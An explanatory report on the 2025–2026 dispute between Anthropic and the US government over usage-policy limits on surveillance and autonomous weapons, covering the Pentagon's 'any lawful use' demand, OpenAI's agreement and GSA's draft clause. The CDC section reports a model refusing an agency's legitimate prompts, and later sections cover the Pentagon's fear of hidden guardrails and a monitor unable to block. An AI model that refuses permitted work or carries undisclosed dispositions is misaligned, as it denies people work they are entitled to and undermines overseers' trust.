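# AI companies' usage policies and the demands of the US government

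## How usage policies bind government customers, and the 2025 dispute over surveillance

A usage policy is a set of rules on what a customer may not do with a company's AI model, and the customer accepts it by contract. Developers of large models commonly publish one. These policies usually ban uses such as malware, fraud and weapons design, and the bans never affect most customers. Governments are a harder case because some policies also restrict surveillance and the use of force, which governments lawfully engage in every day.

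In the United States the conflict has centred on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 officials in the Trump administration complained that Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance hampered federal law enforcement. In 2026 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) demanded the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic kept two of its limits, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. A federal district court in California ruled in August 2026 that the government had acted illegally in making the designation. A month later an appeals court sided with the Pentagon, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both cases raise the practical question of what a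 usage policy lets a company do to a government customer.

### How the rules reach an agency

Federal agencies can get Claude directly from Anthropic, or through a prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government. When Anthropic announced its own Pentagon agreement in July 2025, it named Palantir, a data analytics firm that builds Claude into software on classified networks, and Amazon Web Services, whose cloud infrastructure delivers the models to national security agencies. Agencies can also buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the rest of the government. GSA's main purchasing program is the Multiple Award Schedule, which it says offers commercial products at pre-negotiated rates and had over $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2025.

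Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds customers by contract, whichever route they use to get Claude. The current version applies to customers who get it through cloud providers and resellers, and to the end users of other companies' products that include Claude. On the Pentagon's platforms, it was the contractors who agreed to the policy.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that order from the GSA schedule through the reseller Carahsoft allow an agency to use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy, which is attached in full. The terms class Claude as a commercial item under federal procurement rules, so the company's terms govern the government's rights to use it, and an agency that wants wider rights must negotiate a written addendum. Unless a change in the law requires the revision, a revised policy applies only from the agency's next order or purchase of extra services,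 and the two sides have agreed to negotiate if the agency considers the revision material.

Federal customers differ most from private ones in how the policy is enforced. A company that breaks the policy risks losing access at once and must defend Anthropic against lawsuits that arise from the breach. Federal agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars spending money that Congress has not appropriated, do not have to defend Anthropic, and it is doubtful that Anthropic could cut off their access at once. One clause lets Anthropic suspend or terminate an agency's use after a breach, but only as the law permits, including the Contract Disputes Act, which governs claims under federal contracts. Another clause requires Anthropic to bring its claim under that act, keep performing until the dispute is finally resolved, and comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, a government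 official. Together, the clauses seem to require Anthropic to keep supplying the model while it argues that the customer is misusing it. Even if Anthropic won, it would recover little money, because the terms exclude consequential damages and cap most liability at twelve months' fees.

An agency can also ask for different rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024 until mid-September 2025, already let the company tailor its restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, provided that the remaining safeguards were adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship,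 disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

Those exceptions widened over time. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for Pentagon platforms as of January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. So the Pentagon never worked under the policy for ordinary customers, and the later dispute concerned the restrictions that remained after Anthropic had already made substantial concessions.

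### Training, safeguards and contract

The same ruling distinguishes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, so it may decline some requests by itself. Second, safeguards that run alongside the model detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. Third, users agree under the usage policy not to use Claude for certain applications for which, in the words of Anthropic's evidence to the court, the model "has not been developed or is not ready".

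Claude Gov, the set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, has a different mix of safeguards. Like every Claude model, these are shaped by training, but Anthropic adjusted the result and advertised in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The only remaining real-time safeguard is a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The contractual policy is the looser version used for the Pentagon.

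The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons therefore depend almost entirely on the contract, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and the model then runs on systems that Anthropic cannot enter. The company does not see the prompts and cannot alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot push out an update as a software firm would, because a change means training a new model to replace the old one. If an analyst used Claude Gov to sift Americans' communications in bulk, Anthropic could learn of it only from the customer, a contractor or the press.

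These facts come from the California court, which relied on Anthropic's sworn statements and found that the government had not rebutted them. At a hearing in May 2026, the Pentagon argued that the military and its vendors could not rely on a company that might cut off its services at any time over its "ideological" views on AI safety, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lawfare describes a further worry that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its private view of morality, at some risk to soldiers and civilians.

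The worry about hidden guardrails is the stronger of the two because it concerns training, which Anthropic fully controls and customers can inspect only from outside. The California court answered that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Testing can only sample a model's behaviour, so it will not rule out every hidden disposition. But that is a reason for caution about all vendors' models, including those of companies with no usage restrictions.

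A 2025 incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows that a model's refusal can be very different from a contractual ban. The CDC was using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and the third-party partners involved so that the agency could use the model for its mission. The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly in the California case. The court gave it little weight because nothing in the record suggested that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the fix.

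The CDC was blocked from doing work that Anthropic was willing to support once it heard of the problem. Under the company's current policy, running into a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. A contractual ban fails in the opposite way, because it forbids a use but leaves the model able to carry it out. For an agency, a refusal is the more immediate nuisance because it stops work in the middle of a task, so it is understandable that government lawyers kept returning to the CDC case. But the case is weak evidence about the surveillance and weapons limits, because those limits were in a contract and the model that refused the CDC was not the one the Pentagon used.

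### Anthropic's federal business in 2025

The government bought Claude despite the usage restrictions. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions in place throughout.

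In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude at the highest security levels for cloud services that handle unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic. The $200 million usually reported for the agreement is a ceiling on what the Pentagon might spend.

The August deal was much broader. On August 12, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1. *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (Washington Technology, 2025) noted that OpenAI had made a similar offer first and that Anthropic had recently joined the GSA schedule. FedScoop reported that approval for members of Congress and the judiciary was still pending. The California ruling calls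 the product in this deal Claude Gov, which does not match GSA's announcement. Anthropic had reserved Claude Gov for agencies that work in classified environments.

The $1 deal made Claude available to civilian departments that contain police and immigration agencies, and the general policy was strictest for law enforcement.

### The surveillance complaints

The friction became public about a month later, when the news site Semafor published *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). The story cited two senior officials, who spoke anonymously and said Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. According to the story, the policy limited the use of Claude by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the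 Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement because all three conduct surveillance.

The officials worried that Anthropic enforced its policy selectively, according to politics, and kept its terms vague so that it could interpret them broadly. One of them said that the company's position amounted to a moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. They also had a practical objection, because in some cases the Claude models on Amazon's government cloud were the only top-tier models cleared for top secret work, so a contractor that Anthropic refused had no comparable alternative.

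Albergotti also compared AI models with ordinary software. An agency that buys Microsoft Office doesn't have to worry about whether it uses the spreadsheets to track weapons or pencils, and the government has generally disapproved of vendors who choose which uses to allow. But an agency might pay for an AI model and only then discover that it can't use the model for the work it had planned.

Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor, but a representative told the technology site Gizmodo that the company had built Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community, that the service held a high-level federal security authorisation, and that Claude was available across the intelligence agencies (*Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*). That rebuts any suggestion that Anthropic was shunning the government, but it does not address the charge of selective enforcement.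 Gizmodo's writer defended the company more bluntly, arguing that law enforcement has watched people without warrants before, and that a firm that stays out of such work is protecting itself legally as much as taking an ethical stand.

The evidence in Semafor's story makes the charge of political enforcement hard to accept or dismiss. The restriction dates from June 2024 at the latest, before this administration took office, and Semafor acknowledged that the position was old. But Anthropic could still apply the rule unevenly, because it can grant exceptions "in Anthropic's judgment". Settling the question would require comparing requests that Anthropic granted with similar ones that it refused, and the officials offered no such comparison.

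The complaint about vagueness has more merit, though it fits the newer wording better than the old. The 2024 policy banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", except for back-office work such as accounting and document summaries, and the analysis of data to find missing persons. It separately banned tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and gave facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. A new version took effect on September 15, 2025, days before the Semafor story. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic explained that the old exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted, and said that what it allowed and prohibited had not changed. However, the section's new heading referred to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", which gives a police contractor little guidance. Semafor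 observed that the policy never defined "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context.

Anthropic's policy has since become more specific but no more lenient. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current text to November 12, 2026. That text bars users from monitoring, among other things, people's online activities and associations without consent. It also covers the analysis of data already collected and explicitly names monitoring in law enforcement investigations.

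OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Semafor and Gizmodo both read as leaving room for monitoring that the law allows. On that reading, the rule would not stop the FBI from tracking a suspect's phone under a warrant, because a judge has authorised the tracking. Anthropic's rule depended instead on the consent of the person being tracked, which investigators would not ask for. OpenAI's wording in effect let Congress and the courts decide which surveillance was acceptable. The officials objected to Anthropic's policy because a lawful use could still need the company's permission.

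## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use and its break with Anthropic

The Pentagon raised the same objection in the autumn of 2025, when it began talks with Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dates the demand to September and calls it an abrupt change, because the Pentagon had not, to Anthropic's knowledge, objected to the restrictions before.

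### From the GenAI.mil talks to the ultimatum

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. From December 4, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, traded emails and draft contract language about those limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the private negotiations had stayed respectful. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the proposed guardrails were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it wanted one.

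By then the Pentagon's negotiating position had become policy. In a strategy memorandum issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the acquisition office 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what its makers intend). After January 9, Michael could not let Anthropic keep its two limits without making an exception to Hegseth's order.

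According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the order's "any lawful use" clause means that AI in weapons need only meet the legal standard for any use of force, with no requirement of "meaningful human control". But Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the department's long-standing preference for such control, so commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

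Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In February, a senior administration official said the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The Pentagon was demanding the same terms from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the official claimed that one of the three had accepted and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

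Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not call the models unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". By then, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying the military's new internal network, according to AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026).

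Hegseth threatened to take one of two actions if Anthropic refused. He might designate the company a supply chain risk, barring it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry to meet defence needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits. The designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security, but invoking the act would treat it as essential. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called the threats "inherently contradictory".

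The two threats are partly compatible. The more the military depends on a product, the more damage an unreliable supplier can do, so the same tool can be both essential and risky. But a designation takes Claude out of military systems, whereas the Defense Production Act would have kept it there and forced an unwilling company to go on supplying it. An official who seriously suspected Anthropic of sabotage would hardly consider forcing it to supply the military. The threats are easier to explain as pressure to sign than as a judgment about security.

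Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that it was up to the Pentagon to choose its contractors, and promised to keep Claude available during any handover.

### The February 27 orders and the March 4 email

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military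 could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military and have all invested in Anthropic, so the ban, read literally, threatened the company's funding as well as its sales.

When Hegseth's post appeared, Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic by phone and was suggesting that the company allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans, according to a person familiar with the negotiations cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that night. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

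Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and said it stood with the president against attempts to "politicize" national security work. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The State Department told staff in internal messages to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. By early March, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had cut off or suspended access, or were preparing to, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal housing finance regulator also dropped Claude, although neither had any obvious use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The breadth of these cuts fits better with Trump's statement that the government would never do business with Anthropic again than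 with a worry about military operations.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing the formal designation. In a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Michael described Claude as a black box controlled by a "hostile party", and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He added that he hoped it would work, because he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter later that day.

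The same day, the tech news site The Information published a leaked internal post from February 27 in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". On March 5, Amodei (2026) apologised for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said that talks in the preceding days had been productive.

Government lawyers pointed to the continued talks and argued that a department trying to punish Anthropic's speech would have stopped negotiating once the company went public. The California court concluded from the same talks that part of the government was pursuing a deal while Hegseth and Trump made an example of a critic. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit had instead named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain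 Risk" Designation* (2026).

The email fits a dispute over contract terms much better than a fear of tampering. New wording could settle which uses Anthropic allowed, but it could not stop a hostile company from corrupting a model before delivery. If Michael believed Anthropic might do that, it is hard to see why he was close to signing a deal with the company.

### The Maduro raid and the disputed phone call

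Michael's memo relied partly on two episodes that the sides describe very differently. One seems to concern the January 2026 operation in which US forces, using Claude through Palantir, captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude played a part in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters.

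Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a more neutral account. He said Anthropic officials asked Palantir questions because an image had circulated of Claude running alongside Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, during the operation. His account makes it more likely that someone at Anthropic asked, but he did not describe the questions as disapproving.

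In a court declaration, Michael wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of using the technology in an operation. The California court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the morality of the operation or something else, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection. Michael conceded in a memo that the existing terms clearly permitted the use, so the usage policy was not an obstacle. A military customer may reasonably wonder whether a supplier that raises such questions will one day act on its doubts, but one ambiguous remark is weak evidence of hostility.

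The other episode took place at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in the "operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies ever saying it wanted an approval role, and Amodei wrote that the two limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The California court treated the proposed call as an offer to permit exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

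These accounts could describe the same conversation. Anthropic could sincerely regard the call as a concession, because a ban it will waive on request is looser than an absolute one. An officer with minutes to act would instead see a private firm deciding whether an operation could go ahead. Michael's complaint therefore has some substance, but only for operations that fell within the two forbidden categories.

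### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about accountability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", as CGTN (2026) reported. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no such power over Anthropic. On this view, a company that forbids something the law allows overrides a choice that belongs to elected institutions.

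The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country's future, sell to the military, and then decide when the country may use the technology to defend itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that once military systems rely on a critical tool, a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on it creates a risk to operations, even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

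The Pentagon had reason to worry about its dependence on Claude. Claude was deeply integrated into Maven, which gives troops a single picture of intelligence from many sensors, and Shanahan called it the most widely deployed AI system in the US military. Grey areas in Anthropic's policy make this dependence a bigger problem. For example, analysts might want to search the purchased location records of a million Americans for one foreign agent. Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence but forbids mass domestic surveillance, and this search could count as either. The official who spoke to Axios said negotiating such cases one at a time was unworkable, which is surely right during a war.

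Still, "veto" overstates the power of a company that could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) asserted that, to the best of the company's knowledge, the two limits had not affected a single government mission, but the company was in a poor position to know because it could not see how Claude was used. The timing also counts against the institute's argument, because the Pentagon built Claude into its systems with both limits in force and then asked for new terms. The argument would fit a vendor that added conditions after the military had come to rely on it.

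The government also argues that a supplier's limits are unnecessary because the law already restrains the military. Amodei replies that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Any one record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine millions of them into a picture of each person's life, at a scale no team of analysts could manage. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could use Claude for this wherever current law permits it. Michael's reported proposal about bulk data suggests that the two sides discussed this use in the talks, though the report relies on one anonymous source.

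Congress could close the gap, and Amodei noted that the practice already faces opposition there from both parties. A usage policy is a poor substitute for a statute, because it binds only one company's customers and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. That does not justify Anthropic helping with the surveillance in the meantime. The word "lawful" is also ambiguous in some cases, and under the Pentagon's clause the government's lawyers would normally be the first to interpret it. Defense One noted that a growing number of lawmakers doubted the administration's ability to understand or follow the law, citing attacks on unarmed boats.

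Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, which put troops and civilians at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the California court much the same. Their support carries some weight because they worked for Anthropic's competitors, although Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

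The Pentagon can reply that it tests models itself and that no contract clause obliges it to field a weapon that fails. That reply is less reassuring because Hegseth told the department in January to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that it did not accept. More reliable models would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons, but more capable ones would make mass surveillance, his other objection, easier.

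## What other companies accepted and what GSA proposed

OpenAI signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists those two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. How binding these limits are depends on a few sentences that OpenAI published from the contract.

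### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

The main sentence lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", and most of the restrictions that follow repeat existing rules. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction has no effect where no rule requires human control, and Hegseth can change department policy himself. The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but again tied the ban to a list of existing laws and directives. It did not prohibit the bulk analysis of purchased data on Americans that Amodei had warned about.

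The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal and that some ChatGPT users moved to Claude, which became the top app in Apple's store. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to the deal. The first provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been trying to de-escalate but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

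The amendment was a real concession because it explicitly covers purchased data. Despite the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", the ban is better read as extending beyond surveillance that is already illegal. Otherwise the sentence about purchased data would have almost no effect, since agencies can usually buy such data legally. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are bigger loopholes. US surveillance law already distinguishes between targeting Americans and collecting their communications incidentally while targeting foreigners. An office that searched a mixed dataset for foreign agents could process many Americans' records and maintain that it never intended to surveil them.

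OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI published, so its legal force is unclear. The promise may also not cover military bodies that do closely related work. Jack Poulson, who writes about defence contracting, has reported a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations but is not formally an intelligence agency. The Intercept (2026) argued that a week of muddled messages had only raised more questions about how far OpenAI would go for the government.

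OpenAI defended the deal mainly by pointing to its technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, including classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and the company can terminate the contract if the government breaks it. OpenAI argued that other labs had weakened their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's Claude Gov, whose only live monitor cannot block anything. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI could catch misuse that Anthropic could not see.

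Other parts of OpenAI's defence are weaker. The company said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only deal does not allow. But a weapon with a working data link could in principle receive its targets from a model in the cloud. OpenAI also said that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. But the published part of the contract cites a dated version only for the directive on autonomous weapons. It cites the surveillance statutes by name and year of enactment, and does not exclude later amendments.

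### The published contracts and the other companies

In September, a freedom of information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with AI companies, which raised questions about OpenAI's claim to control its own safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes one document that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with the company.

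The government's handling of the document makes those denials hard to assess. The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number. The February 27 contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. Officials promised to supply the correct document but gave no date.

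The phrase shows what the Pentagon wanted, even though it was a draft. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, like those at the CDC, and Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as refusing less. Khlaaf was equally uneasy about companies setting the limits, because she sees decisions in warfare as the state's responsibility. Her objection applies to both Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's.

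The rest of the documents concern the deals that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each signed in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes that ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic's agreement to these purposes makes it hard to portray the company as opposed to military work. The Intercept reported that the contracts also called for "risk forecasting", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their own future models. Amodei had based his limits on a judgment about how models fail, and the Pentagon was paying the companies for the same kind of judgment.

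These purposes are broad, but they do not show which uses each company now allows on classified networks. The only contract in the set for those networks is OpenAI's, and Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' equivalent documents.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced contracts for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Reflection AI, founded in 2024, had not yet announced a commercial product.

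OpenAI published the clause in which it accepted any lawful use. The other six companies very probably accepted the term too, because Hegseth had ordered in a January memorandum that every AI contract include it by early July, and the Pentagon had just blacklisted a supplier that refused it. Some of the six may have obtained qualifications to the term like OpenAI's, which OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer to every AI company.

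### GSA's March draft

GSA proposed a similar rule for the agencies that buy through its contracts, including the civilian law enforcement agencies whose contractors had run into Anthropic's surveillance ban in 2025. On March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA released a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require a vendor to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

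A vendor could therefore not have relied on a contractual ban, and would probably have had to switch off filters that enforced one. It is less clear what would have happened when a model refused a request because of its training. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, doubted that a contractor could guarantee that a model would never refuse without making the changes that GSA said it was not requiring. They also gave the government's side, which is that an agency wants what it has paid for, without interference from a vendor's commercial or political calculations. GSA buys for many agencies, and a single rule would spare them from checking every vendor's policy before each new task.

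The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms of the contractor or its suppliers, a sharp break from GSA's usual practice. GSA's Schedule contracts normally include vendors' standard commercial terms, but the draft did not mention them, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's usage policy could have stayed attached to its Schedule terms, but the clause would have prevailed wherever the two conflicted. A vendor could have kept a limit only if the agency agreed to revise the licence for a particular order.

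The draft made the contractor responsible for every "Service Provider", meaning anyone who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) concluded that contractors would have to pass the requirements on to their vendors and subcontractors.

Baker Botts, another law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another developer's model, which the company uses under a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate. If the department asks for a lawful analysis that the developer's usage policy forbids, the company must deliver it, because it has promised the government any lawful use. But it has also promised the developer to follow the policy, and the developer can cut off its access for breaking that promise.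 The clause would have put the most pressure on the company, which has the least power to change the usage policy. The developer has no contract with the department and may not know that the department uses its model.

Contractors objected to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited licence and GSA's use of an informal process. GSA responded by extending the comment period to April 3 and postponing the clause by one update of its Schedule contracts, to Refresh 32 (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The law firm Bradley (2026) says existing contract holders would have 60 days to accept that update or risk losing their contracts.

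### The June draft and the clause's status

GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. The licence is still irrevocable, but GSA removed the words about any lawful purpose. The licence is now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to the text quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It covers only the model's commercially available features, unless the contract specifies otherwise.

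GSA dropped the ban on refusals altogether, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Ramsden and Loring wrote two days after publication that the ban remained in paragraph (b), but that seems to be a mistake, because paragraph (b) of the June text contains definitions.

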